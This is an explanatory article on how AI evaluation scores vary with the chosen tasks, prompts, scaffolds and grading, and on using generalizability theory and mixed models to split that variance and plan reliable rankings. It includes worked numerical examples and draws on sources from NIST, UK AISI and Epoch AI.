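# How much AI evaluation results depend on the choice of tasks and on the elicitation method

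## What a benchmark score depends on

In an AI evaluation, someone gives a model a set of problems, scores the answers and reports a number, often the percentage the model got right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and buyers and governments rely on them to compare models and judge how capable one is. The score depends on the model, but also on which problems the evaluator chose. It also depends on how the evaluator got the model to work on them, which includes the wording of the instructions, the software around the model, the tools it could use and the amount of text it could produce before it had to stop. Two evaluators testing the same model in good faith can make different choices and publish different scores.

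Schools and civil services faced this problem long before computers. In 1890 the economist Francis Edgeworth, in *Problems in Probabilities*, asked how much a candidate's success in a competitive examination depended on who marked the papers. He calculated that in one competition for fifty government clerkships, a different set of equally competent examiners would most probably have displaced seven of the fifty winners. The statistician Karl Pearson, in *Statistical Investigations*, recalled that passing the London Matriculation also depended largely on which examiner received the paper. Edgeworth and Pearson looked only at the marker, but the questions matter too, since another paper on the same syllabus would have suited other pupils. *Component reliability in GCSE and GCE*, a later study of British school examinations, analyses candidates, questions and markers together. Cronbach, Gleser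 and colleagues (1972), in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, had already set out the general theory, called generalizability theory, which is used to estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. Some researchers now apply it to AI, with models in place of pupils.

### From task to published number

A task is one problem that an evaluator scores. It can be a short question, like the one UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses to introduce its evaluation software, Inspect. In that question, a sweater is in a bucket on the patio, Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the correct answer is the pantry. A task can also take many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example in which a model has to repair a program that lets people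 log in with an empty password.

The evaluator first chooses the task set, which is the collection of tasks the model actually faces, say a hundred stories like Hannah's. Someone else could have written stories with more characters, or had the characters hide money and lie about it. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* treats every test as a sample. A benchmark of two hundred coding problems is only a sample of the coding problems that exist, and with a fresh sample the order of the models would shift a little. A benchmark is a task set published together with a scoring rule. GPQA-Diamond, for instance, consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Even a published benchmark doesn't fix the task set completely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500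 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble.

Next the evaluator applies an elicitation method, or method for short. The term covers everything the evaluator chooses about how to make the model perform: prompt, answer format, reasoning strategy, tools, token budget (a token is a word or piece of a word, and the budget caps how many the model may use). An everyday example is the instruction to think step by step and then give a single letter. For GPQA-Diamond the questions and answer options are fixed, so one might expect everyone to run it alike. Epoch AI compared four popular software libraries and found four set-ups. They differ in wording and also in temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of each next token:

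| Library | Instruction to reason step by step | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | yes | 0 (for models reached over the internet) |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | yes | 0.5 |
| Groq's openbench | no | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | no | 1.0 |

Stanford AIMS Lab compares the effect of prompt wording to that of test format in education, where students with the same knowledge can get different marks on different kinds of exam. The effect is milder in education.

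The login repair takes more than a prompt, because the model has to open files, change them and test the result. This requires a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of the state of the work and turns the model's outputs into actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, is one example. A model and its scaffold together form a system, so the same Claude model in OpenHands, another coding scaffold, is a different system from the one in Claude Code. The evaluator also has to choose the computer on which the system runs. Anthropic reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, if the memory limit leaves no headroom, a momentary spike in memory use can shut down an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

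Evaluators also have to decide how much of this process to standardise. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends scoring every model the same way but allows more flexibility in how evaluators obtain the answers. Identical prompts make models easier to compare, but if a prompt works badly with a given model, the result is a poor guide to what that model could do with a better one. The resulting shortfall in measured performance is called the elicitation gap.

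A run is one attempt at one task by one model with one method. If the same model gets the same task again with nothing changed, that is a second run, and the answer may differ. Most evaluators let the model sample its words with some randomness, so a score from a single evaluation includes chance, as *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, points out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for reasons such as the way a provider batches requests. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of whether models can operate particle-physics software, repeated its whole task set five times with a scorer that always gives the same verdict on the same output. Some tasks still flipped between pass and fail, so the change had to come from what the models produced.

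An evaluator can run each task once or several times and, at least for models that many companies host, can choose which company's servers to use. Epoch AI found that some providers returned empty answers or cut them off early, and an evaluator has to decide whether to count such an answer as a failure or retry the task.

A benchmark score also depends on how answers are graded. Suppose the model answers Hannah's question with "She'll check the pantry, since she put it there herself." A program that accepts only the single word "pantry" marks this wrong, while a looser program, or a second model acting as judge, marks it right. Longer tasks leave more room for such problems. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench found mismatches between instructions and tests. For example, a task may require a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look in only one location, so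 a capable system fails because of the missing instruction. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while booking a flight. It failed the task as written, though in Anthropic's view it had found the customer a better solution.

Finally, a score depends on how the evaluator combines many results into one number. A system that passes a certain task three times in four will, over three runs, pass at least once about 98% of the time and pass all three about 42% of the time. The first figure suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, while the second suits a company whose customers expect the same good service every day. When Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, it takes each model's highest score across settings and rescales multiple-choice scores so that pure guessing counts as zero. Another organisation might reasonably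 use the mean score and not adjust for guessing.

Published benchmark scores often don't show how much they depend on evaluation settings. In October 2024, Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and claimed a score of 65% on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI ran the same model on the benchmark sixteen times and got an average of 55%. Epoch attributed the difference to evaluation settings but could not tell which ones, because people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt and temperature.

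The terminology is confusing because it varies between sources. Anthropic calls a run a "trial" and a scaffold an "agent harness", while many statisticians call a task an "item". In UK AISI's Inspect, "task" means the entire evaluation, which consists of a dataset, a "solver" that produces the answers, and a scorer.

### Main effects and interactions

Some choices of task and elicitation method raise or lower every model's score together, while others change which model ranks first. Two methods and a few tasks are enough to show the difference.

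With the first method, the model answers in a single reply. With the second, it may write and run a short program before it answers. The tasks are to add up a short list of expenses, to add up a long list in several currencies, and to decide whether a customer's email is sarcastic. Here are invented pass rates, in runs out of a hundred:

| Task | Single reply | With a program |
|---|---|---|
| Short expense list | 60 | 80 |
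| Long expense list | 30 | 50 |
| Customer's email | 70 | 40 |

The long expense list is harder than the short one, and scores on it are thirty points lower with both methods. This is a main effect, the average shift that a task, method or model produces across everything the evaluator combines it with. The program also has a main effect, since it raises scores by twenty points on either list. An evaluator who used only long lists would report lower scores than one who used only short lists, but both would conclude that the program helps.

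On the email, however, the single reply wins by thirty points, perhaps because the model writes a program that searches for angry words, finds none, and relies on that result. A departure like this, specific to a combination of task and method, is called an interaction. It makes the winning method depend on which tasks are included. On average, the program wins by 65 to 45 over the two expense lists, but the single reply wins by 65 to 60 over the short list and the email. Over all three tasks the program leads by about three points, which is not close to the gap on any one of them.

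An interaction does not have to reverse the order. If the program's lead had only shrunk from twenty points to five on the email, that would also be an interaction, but it would not matter to someone who only wanted to know which did better.

Edgeworth relied on the same distinction. When one examiner marked consistently higher than another, he subtracted the constant difference before measuring their disagreement, because it raised all the competitors' marks equally and "does not disturb their order". Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) state in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that main effects cancel on AI leaderboards only when everything being compared is tested under the same conditions. Suppose one team tests the single reply on the short list and another tests the program on the long list. The single reply scores 60 and the program scores 50, so the single reply looks better, although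 the program scores twenty points higher when both are tested on the same list. This can happen on leaderboards that collect results from many sources.

Models also interact with questions and scaffolds. A model that has memorised a question will do better on it than its general ability would predict, and a scaffold can suit one model and hamper another. Statisticians estimate how large these effects are in a real evaluation by splitting the variance of the scores between its sources.

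### What the score is supposed to prove

Whether a source of variation matters depends on the claim being made. If the claim is that one model beats another, and both were tested on the same tasks with the same method, the difficulty of the tasks doesn't affect the comparison, and neither does a weakness in the prompt that lowers both scores equally. The comparison can still be wrong if the tasks or the method happen to favour one model, or because of chance, which matters most when the models perform similarly.

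Hardy and colleagues point out that a good fit between a model and its scaffold is a real advantage for a company buying the complete system. For a researcher ranking the models themselves, the same fit is a source of error, because it may vanish with the next scaffold. Epoch AI therefore sees two reasonable ways to test models on long tasks. Evaluators can use one standard scaffold to compare models, or test the leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do.

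When the claim is that one method beats another, the model is among the conditions that may favour one side, so a prompt that wins with one model can lose with the next. The tasks can also favour one side, as the sarcastic email did. Evaluators usually improve a method by trying it out, and if they do this on the tasks they later report, they may have fitted the method to those tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation, and advises evaluators to adjust their methods on one group of tasks and report results on another.

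The third claim, "this model reaches this level", is about a single model, so an error that shifts every model's score equally doesn't cancel out as it would in a comparison. Harder tasks lower the measured level, and a lenient judge raises it. A poor elicitation method also lowers it, which is a particular problem for anyone who wants to conclude that a model can't do something dangerous. Edgeworth already distinguished between examinations that award a fixed number of prizes and those that set a fixed mark for honours. If an examiner takes ten marks off everyone, the same candidates win prizes, but some miss honours.

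A benchmark score also depends on which questions it is meant to cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for the wider population because it has to account for which questions the benchmark's makers happened to pick, which doesn't matter for a claim about the fixed questions alone. Likewise, two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's own questions while it remains uncertain which would do better across the wider population.

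## How the variance of scores is split between tasks and methods

When evaluators test several methods on the same tasks, the scores differ partly because some tasks are harder and partly because some methods work better. The variance measures this spread as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If a score is the sum of independent influences, its variance is the sum of their variances, so an evaluator can work out how much of the total comes from each influence.

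### One equation for every score

The usual starting point is an equation known as the cross-classified model. Each score belongs to a task and to a method at once, and neither sits inside the other. The score on run $r$ of task $t$ with method $m$ is

$$Y_{tmr} = \mu + T_t + M_m + (TM)_{tm} + \varepsilon_{tmr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. The task effect $T_t$ is how far task $t$'s average score across methods is above or below $\mu$, and the method effect $M_m$ is how far method $m$'s average score across tasks is above or below $\mu$. The interaction $(TM)_{tm}$ is the part of the average score for this combination of task and method that can't be predicted from $\mu$ and the two main effects. The residual $\varepsilon_{tmr}$ is the random variation in a single run, plus anything else the equation leaves out.

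If the effects are independent, the variance of a single score is the sum of four variance components:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \sigma^2_T + \sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{TM} + \sigma^2_\varepsilon$$

The task component is large when tasks differ a lot in difficulty, and the method component is large when some methods do better on average across all tasks. A large interaction component means a method's lead grows, shrinks or reverses from task to task. A large residual component means repeating the same run often gives a different result. The square root of a component is in score points, so a task component of 400 means tasks typically lie about 20 points from the mean.

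AI models enter the equation as a third source. They bring a main effect of their own, an interaction with tasks, an interaction with methods, and a three-way interaction, which makes eight components in all:

| Component | What makes it large |
|---|---|
| Task | Some problems are harder for every model with every method |
| Method | Step-by-step reasoning raises scores across the board |
| Model | One model is more capable than another |
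| Task × method | Writing a program helps with sums and hurts with sarcasm |
| Task × model | A model has memorised some of the questions |
| Method × model | A scaffold suits the model its developers built it for |
| Task × method × model | Web search helps one model on one task, because only that model finds the page with the answer |
| Residual | Repeated runs disagree |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds more sources of variance, including temperature and, where one language model grades another, the choice of judge. Messing's equation counts different scaffolds as different prompts, so its prompt components would include any scaffold effect. It models only two-way interactions and leaves higher-order ones in the error term. The three-way interactions that Messing tested were statistically detectable but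 too small to matter.

### Twelve scores, worked through

Three methods have each attempted tasks A to D. The accuracies are invented, and there is one figure for each combination:

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 20 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 50 |
| Method 2 | 30 | 35 | 70 | 73 | 52 |
| Method 3 | 22 | 46 | 62 | 94 | 56 |
| Average | 24 | 42 | 64 | 80.7 | 52.7 |

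This is a crossed design, because every method is run on every task. In a nested design, each method would have its own tasks. Suppose method 1 had been run only on tasks A and B, and method 2 only on C and D. Their averages would be 32.5 and 71.5, so method 2 would look 39 points better, although it leads by only two points when both are run on all four tasks. Nesting also hides the interaction between task and method, because a task run with only one method could be easy in general or easy only for that method.

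Many real evaluations mix nested and crossed designs. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a statistical framework from UK AISI, describes questions nested in subdomains, which are nested in domains such as coding or reasoning. Several models usually answer all the questions, so models are crossed with the whole structure.

To find the components for the table, the evaluator first computes three mean squares. For tasks, the distances of the task averages from the overall average are −28.7, −10.7, 11.3 and 28.0, and their squares add up to 1848. The evaluator multiplies this sum by three, the number of methods behind each average, and divides by three, one less than the number of tasks, so the mean square for tasks is also 1848. For methods, the squared distances add up to 18.7, and the same calculation gives a mean square of 18.7 × 4 ÷ 2, or 37.3.

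The interaction is calculated from the differences between the actual scores and the scores predicted from the two main effects. For task D with method 3, the predicted score is 80.7 + 3.3 = 84 and the actual score is 94, a difference of ten points. The squared differences for all twelve task-method pairs add up to 380. Dividing by six, which is (4 − 1) × (3 − 1), gives an interaction mean square of 63.3.

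A mean square is not yet a component, because the task and method averages also contain some interaction and chance. Statistical theory gives the value each mean square would have on average if the evaluator could repeat the whole exercise with fresh tasks and methods. Stanford AIMS Lab derives these expected mean squares for models and questions, and the algebra is the same here:

| Source | Mean square | Expected value | Estimated component |
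|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1848 | $\sigma^2_{TM} + \sigma^2_\varepsilon + 3\sigma^2_T$ | (1848 − 63.3) ÷ 3 = 594.9 |
| Methods | 37.3 | $\sigma^2_{TM} + \sigma^2_\varepsilon + 4\sigma^2_M$ | (37.3 − 63.3) ÷ 4 = −6.5 |
| Interaction and chance | 63.3 | $\sigma^2_{TM} + \sigma^2_\varepsilon$ | 63.3 |

The method component is negative, which is impossible for a true variance, so the evaluator sets it to zero, even though method 3 averages six points more than method 1. Each average covers only four tasks, so the three would differ even if no method were better in general. The variance from interaction and chance is 63.3, which by itself should give averages over four tasks a variance of 63.3 ÷ 4, or 15.8. The actual variance of the three averages (50, 52 and 56) is 9.3, which is less than one would expect from three equally good methods. Subtracting 15.8 from 9.3 gives the −6.5 in the table.

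The result is less surprising when we look at each task separately. Method 3 beats method 1 by two points on A, one on B, two on C and nineteen on D, so most of its lead comes from one task. Even if the three methods were equally good, the gap between the best and worst averages would typically be nearly seven points, assuming the departures followed a normal distribution.

A variance component of zero doesn't prove that the methods are equal, either, because three methods provide very little information about how much methods vary. Even if methods in general differed with a standard deviation of five points, a mean square of 37.3 or less would occur about one time in five.

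The figure of 63.3 combines the interaction with chance. Method 3 may really suit task D, or it may have been lucky there, and one figure per cell is not enough to tell which. Repeated runs can separate the two. If the evaluator's records showed that each accuracy was a pass rate over a hundred runs, chance would account for a variance of about 20 squared points per pass rate, averaged over the twelve cells, leaving about 43 for the interaction. The evaluator could not make this calculation with only one right-or-wrong answer per cell.

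When tasks, methods and models are crossed, one run per combination is enough to estimate the interactions between any two of them, but not to separate the three-way interaction from chance. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of how evenly models perform across languages, has the same limit because it uses one accuracy figure for each combination of model, benchmark and language.

### Fixed, random and Clark's fallacy

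The calculation treated the four tasks as a sample from a larger population. Statisticians call a source of variance random when it is treated this way, and fixed when the conclusions concern only the tasks or methods that the evaluator tested. The same tasks can be random or fixed, depending on the claim someone wants to make.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that language researchers wrongly generalised from the words they tested to the whole language, a mistake he named the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells the thought experiment he used, which came from an earlier paper by Coleman. One experimenter believes that people handle nouns better than verbs, and another believes the opposite. Suppose both are wrong and there is no difference across the whole language. Each tests a group of people on randomly chosen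 nouns and verbs. The first happens to pick easy nouns and the second easy verbs, so both get statistically significant results in favour of their own theory. Both could get the same results again with new people, because they would be using the same words. Their results hold for the words they tested but don't support a claim about English as a whole.

Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this kind in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, the false positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate. A test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would then give them at least half the time.

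For years psychologists dealt with this by running two analyses, one that treated people as the sample and one that treated words as the sample. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that they did so because classical analysis of variance could handle only one random source. But two separate analyses can't replace one that includes both sources. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, which addresses the same problem in brain imaging, notes that using the two analyses together still doesn't hold false positives to the intended rate.

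Clark's critics thought he had overstated the danger. According to Schuurman's (2011) summary, *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers et al., 1999) argues that Clark assumes researchers draw the words for each condition independently, but in practice they often match the words or rotate them between conditions, which removes most of the bias. This reply applies to AI evaluation too. In Clark's example the words are nested within conditions, since a noun can't also appear on the verb list. When two prompts are tested on the same questions, the matching is perfect, and hard questions can't favour either prompt. But matching removes only the main effect of the questions. One prompt may still suit the chosen questions better than it would suit others, and because of this interaction between prompt and question, the fallacy still applies.

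Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared in random lists of mangoes and peaches, using 500 lists for each condition. On lists of twenty words, it was right 48.2% of the time, with a textbook margin of error of about ±4.4 points. When they reworded the question without changing its meaning, accuracy rose to 76.2%. When they kept the original wording but replaced the fruit with "airedale" and "aspidistra", it fell to 29.6%. The margin of error accounts only for chance differences in which mango lists were drawn. It doesn't measure the uncertainty about how well GPT-4 counts in general, because it is calculated as if the wording of the question and the words in the list made no difference.

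In their results, the share of mangoes in the list also interacted with list length, so testing only one length would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. Raising the share from half to about 70% lowered accuracy on ten-word lists from 89.0% to 70.2% but raised it on thirty-word lists from 12.4% to 19.0%.

Evaluators must partly use their own judgement to decide which sources of variance count as random. Messing treats questions and prompts as random because an evaluator could have drawn others, but treats models as fixed because people choose them deliberately and rarely want to generalise to all models. Stanford AIMS Lab treats models as a sample from a population, which suits someone asking how well a benchmark separates models in general.

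Whether we ask about the tested tasks or the wider population of tasks can change the conclusion. Suppose each accuracy in the table of twelve came from a thousand runs. Method 3's six-point lead over method 1 would then be about six times its standard error, leaving no reasonable doubt that it did better on tasks A to D. But the estimated method component for the wider population of tasks would still be zero, because more runs don't add more tasks.

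### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST brought this distinction into official guidance in February 2026 with AI 800-3, which defines benchmark accuracy as accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions and generalized accuracy as accuracy across the wider population of questions. NIST's *New Report*, the summary released with the publication, shows that evaluators who don't specify which one they mean can misstate the margin of error. A common method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This is valid for generalized accuracy, but it gives too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy because it counts differences in difficulty between questions as uncertainty.

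NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning problems), and Global-MMLU Lite (general-knowledge questions in many languages). It analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which are regression models that include both fixed and random effects and can handle right-or-wrong answers. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages but had narrower margins of error. NIST acknowledges that this precision depends on further assumptions about the data, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulty, and notes that the method offers some ways to check them.

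These equations also split the variance into a between-question part, which reflects differences in performance from one question to another, and a within-question part, which reflects inconsistency when a model answers the same question again. If a model got 83 out of 100 questions right every time and the other 17 wrong every time, all the variance would be between questions. If it instead had an 83% chance of answering each question correctly, its average would still be 83%, but all the variance would be within questions.

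NIST found a milder version of this contrast in two parts of BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether arguments are valid. The models answered individual penguin questions more consistently than individual fallacy questions, but their performance varied more from one penguin question to the next. Repeating questions can therefore make the fallacy score a good deal more precise, while adding new questions would help more with the penguin score.

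The analysis also estimates the difficulty of each question. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry was the hardest subject for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty. Writers' judgments of how difficulty is spread are therefore a poor basis for predicting the size of the task component. Splitting the variance into between-question and within-question parts does not measure the effect of the elicitation method. If every model answers with the same prompt, the prompt affects every score, but its effect is not part of the variance.

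### Scores that are only right or wrong

The equation with which this analysis began adds effects together in percentage points, which causes trouble near the ends of the scale. A method worth twenty points can't raise a task from 90% to 110%. For right-or-wrong scores, statisticians therefore usually add the effects on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing:

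$$\log\frac{p_{tm}}{1-p_{tm}} = \mu + T_t + M_m + (TM)_{tm}$$

This is the logistic mixed model. It has no residual term, because it predicts a probability, and chance enters when a run passes or fails with that probability. To compare chance with the other components, one can imagine that each run has a hidden strength, equal to the log-odds plus a random disturbance, and that the run passes if its strength is above zero. This gives the right probabilities if the disturbance follows what is called the standard logistic distribution, whose variance is $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. The task share for a single run on this hidden, or latent, scale is therefore

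$$\frac{\sigma^2_T}{\sigma^2_T + \sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{TM} + \pi^2/3}$$

The 3.29 comes from the shape of the logistic curve and is the same for every data set. In raw scores, however, the variance due to chance on a single run is $p(1-p)$, which is largest for tasks that a model passes half the time and zero for tasks it always passes or always fails.

The curve also changes what counts as an interaction. Adding one unit of log-odds raises the score on one task from 50% to 73%, but on another from 95% to only 98%. A method that adds one unit on every task has no interaction on the latent scale, yet in percentage points it appears to help much more on the first task.

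The twelve scores show how much this can matter. Suppose again that they are pass rates over a hundred runs. As a rough check, one can convert them to log-odds and repeat the mean-square calculation, which gives these shares for tasks:

| Task share of the variance in | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve pass rates | 90% | 81% |
| Single runs | 22% | 27% |

Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, so the 94% on task D stands out more and the interaction accounts for a larger share of the variance in pass rates. The drop from the first row to the second occurs because the result of a single run is mostly chance, and averaging a hundred runs removes nearly all of that chance variation. All four figures are correct, but each is of little use to a reader without its scale and unit.

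Some analysts also leave $\pi^2/3$ out of the denominator. Stanford AIMS Lab does so when defining an idealised reliability for an evaluator who could observe the log-odds directly. The task share in this example would then be 84% instead of 27%.

In real data the scale sometimes matters less. Messing analysed MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on both scales. Differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72.2% of the variance of the estimated average in the linear analysis and 71.4% in the logistic one. But the share of the prompt terms more than doubled, from 2.7% to 6.1%.

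### Three ways to estimate the components

The mean-square calculation uses the method of moments, which sets each observed summary statistic equal to its expected value and solves for the variance components. It requires only averages and makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. However, it uses little of the information in the data, its simple formulas require a table with no missing scores, and it can produce negative variance estimates.

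Likelihood methods find the non-negative components that make the observed scores most probable. The usual variant, which Messing uses, is restricted maximum likelihood (REML). It adjusts for the data used up in estimating the fixed averages. For the table of twelve scores, REML gives 597 for tasks, zero for methods and 57 for interaction and chance. The last figure is lower than 63.3 because, once the method component is zero, the small spread between the method averages is further evidence that interaction and chance are small. REML also works with missing cells, but the search for the best values can fail when the equation has many components and there is little data. *DEPART* gives this as a reason for using a Bayesian analysis.

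In a Bayesian analysis, the evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of each component are plausible before seeing the data. The evaluator then uses the data to update the prior to a posterior distribution, which shows a range of plausible values, whereas the other two methods start from a single best estimate. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of how well language models serve their intended purpose, compared its Bayesian estimates of the components with a REML fit of the same equation. The order of the components by size was the same under both methods, and the estimates were similar. With enough data, the choice of method may therefore matter little.

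UK AISI's HiBayES is a software package for the Bayesian approach. Its main advantage is partial pooling, which uses results from all groups of tasks to estimate each one and moves the estimate for a group with few results toward the average of the others. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it above all for expensive tests of AI agents, which may produce fewer than twenty results each. In one example, four models attempted tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with only ten repeats per task. Many tasks were either always or never solved, and the package could fit an equation that allows for such extremes.

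Luettgau and colleagues' simplest example uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an estimated accuracy of 47% on 1,257 coding answers and 84% on 6,768 reasoning answers. Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, because reasoning questions outnumber coding questions by more than five to one, whereas the HiBayES estimate of overall performance is about midway between the two domains. Neither figure is wrong, since pooling gives every question equal weight and HiBayES gives every domain equal weight. The researchers grant that averaging the two domain scores would also give a midpoint, but argue that its margin of error would be unreliable.

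The example also shows how strongly a prior can affect estimates when there are few groups. The prior for the standard deviation between domains puts 95% of its weight below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but the two accuracies are about 1.8 apart on that scale. The prior hardly changes the estimated accuracies, because they are based on thousands of answers. But it would sharply lower an estimate of the variance between domains, which is based on only two domains. The same would happen to an estimate of the variance between methods based on three methods.

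Some of the claims for HiBayES go too far. Luettgau and colleagues count two models as equivalent if the plausible range for one lies entirely inside the range for the other. But a range can be wide enough to contain another simply because the model has few results. The package's advantage over simpler tools also varies. When the developers compared two models across several subdomains, ordinary t-tests found differences similar to those found with the package, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement.

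The best evidence for the Bayesian approach concerns small samples. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which implements its analyses in HiBayES, compared this approach with three others, including one that repeatedly resamples whole groups of tasks. On an agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimate of the effect of extra reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the estimate from group resampling. Any prior would provide some of that stability, and a stable estimate can still be wrong. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a rival package for small evaluations, uses non-Bayesian methods but acknowledges that Bayesian ones have advantages when data are scarce.

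### What a share of variance cannot mean

The 90% share of variance that tasks account for is specific to these four tasks and three methods. If the evaluator had used only tasks B and C, leaving out the hardest and the easiest, the task component would have fallen from 595 to 221, and its share from 90% to 78%. The component for interaction and chance would have stayed almost the same, at 63.5.

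The choice of methods has the same kind of effect. Adding a fourth method, a badly written prompt that scores twenty points below method 1 on every task, raises the method share from zero to 16%. Researchers will therefore find that prompts hardly matter if they try only slight rewordings, and they can show that prompts matter by including some terrible ones. Similarly, the model component will be larger in a study that includes both tiny and very capable models than in one that covers only the leading few.

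Each source's share of the variance also depends on whether the variance is that of a single score or of an average. In a safety benchmark that Messing analysed, disagreement between repeated runs was one of the large sources of variance for individual items but contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the benchmark's mean, because averaging over so many results nearly removed it.

Even an accurate share of the variance can be irrelevant to a comparison of methods. Suppose task A had been ten points harder for all three methods, with scores of 10, 20 and 12. The task component would rise from 595 to 811, but the differences between methods would not change, because all the methods face the same tasks.

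The task component matters when estimating a method's absolute score. Given the components in the table, a method's average would have a standard deviation of about 13 points across random sets of four tasks. The difference between two equally good methods on the same four tasks would have a standard deviation of less than 6 points.

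## How many tasks and methods a reliable ranking needs

Once evaluators have estimated the variance components from one evaluation, they can predict how reliable a different one would be, for example one with more tasks and fewer methods. This is the main use of the generalizability theory of Cronbach and colleagues. The estimation step is called a generalizability study, and the prediction step is called a design study or, in most textbooks, a decision study.

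Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, works through an example from a Californian science assessment. Pupils moved between five stations, where they tested which materials conduct electricity, sorted leaves, or worked out why the fish in a lake were dying. Three raters marked every answer. The raters ranked the pupils almost identically, but a pupil who did well at one station often did badly at another. Adding stations therefore improves reliability much more than adding raters. Ten stations with one rater would give a reliability of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for five stations with three raters, while needing only ten marks per pupil instead of fifteen.

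The older Spearman–Brown formula predicts reliability from the number of observations alone. It implies that adding a second rater at five stations would raise reliability from 0.70 to 0.82. The design study gives 0.72, because a second rater doesn't reduce the error that comes from which stations the pupils were given.

### What the coefficient means

The first decision in a design study is the object of measurement, which is whatever the evaluation is meant to rank or score. In California it was the pupil. In an AI evaluation it can be a model, a method or a system. Each object has a true average, the score it would get across all the tasks and other conditions that the claim covers. The generalizability coefficient compares the variance of these true averages with the error that can change the ranking:

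$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{\text{variance of true averages}}{\text{variance of true averages} + \text{relative error variance}}$$

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1. It is approximately the expected correlation between the results of two evaluations of the same design, each with its own random selection of tasks and other conditions. Researchers often aim for at least 0.8. If true averages and errors follow normal distributions, a coefficient of 0.8 means that the evaluation puts about 85% of randomly chosen pairs in the right order. At 0.5 the figure is 75%, and at 0 it is 50%. It is lower for pairs that are close in ability.

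Raising reliability by the same amount takes more additional tasks when reliability is already high. If tasks are the only source of error, Brennan calculates that going from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more tasks, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more.

### Ranking models across tasks and scaffolds

Suppose every model attempts the same $n$ tasks with the same $k$ scaffolds, once per combination, and we rank the models by their average scores. The main effects of tasks and scaffolds, and the interaction between the two, are the same for every model, so they cancel and leave three sources of error.

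The first is the interaction between model and task, which arises, for instance, when a model has memorised one of the questions. Each new task brings a new value of this interaction, so averaging over $n$ tasks divides its variance by $n$ if the values are independent. Running the same task with another scaffold doesn't reduce this variance, since the model has still memorised the question.

The interaction between model and scaffold works the other way round. If a scaffold misreads one model's tool calls, it does so on every task, and only other scaffolds can average this out. Its variance is therefore divided by $k$. The residual takes a new value on every run, so its variance is divided by $nk$. Putting these together gives the formula that Hardy and colleagues use for agent leaderboards:

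$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{model×task}}}{n} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{model×scaffold}}}{k} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{nk}}$$

Repeating the runs reduces only the part of the residual that is due to chance, not the three-way interaction:

| Source of error | More tasks | More scaffolds | More runs per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model × task | helps | no effect | no effect |
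| Model × scaffold | no effect | helps | no effect |
| Model × task × scaffold | helps | helps | no effect |
| Chance | helps | helps | helps |

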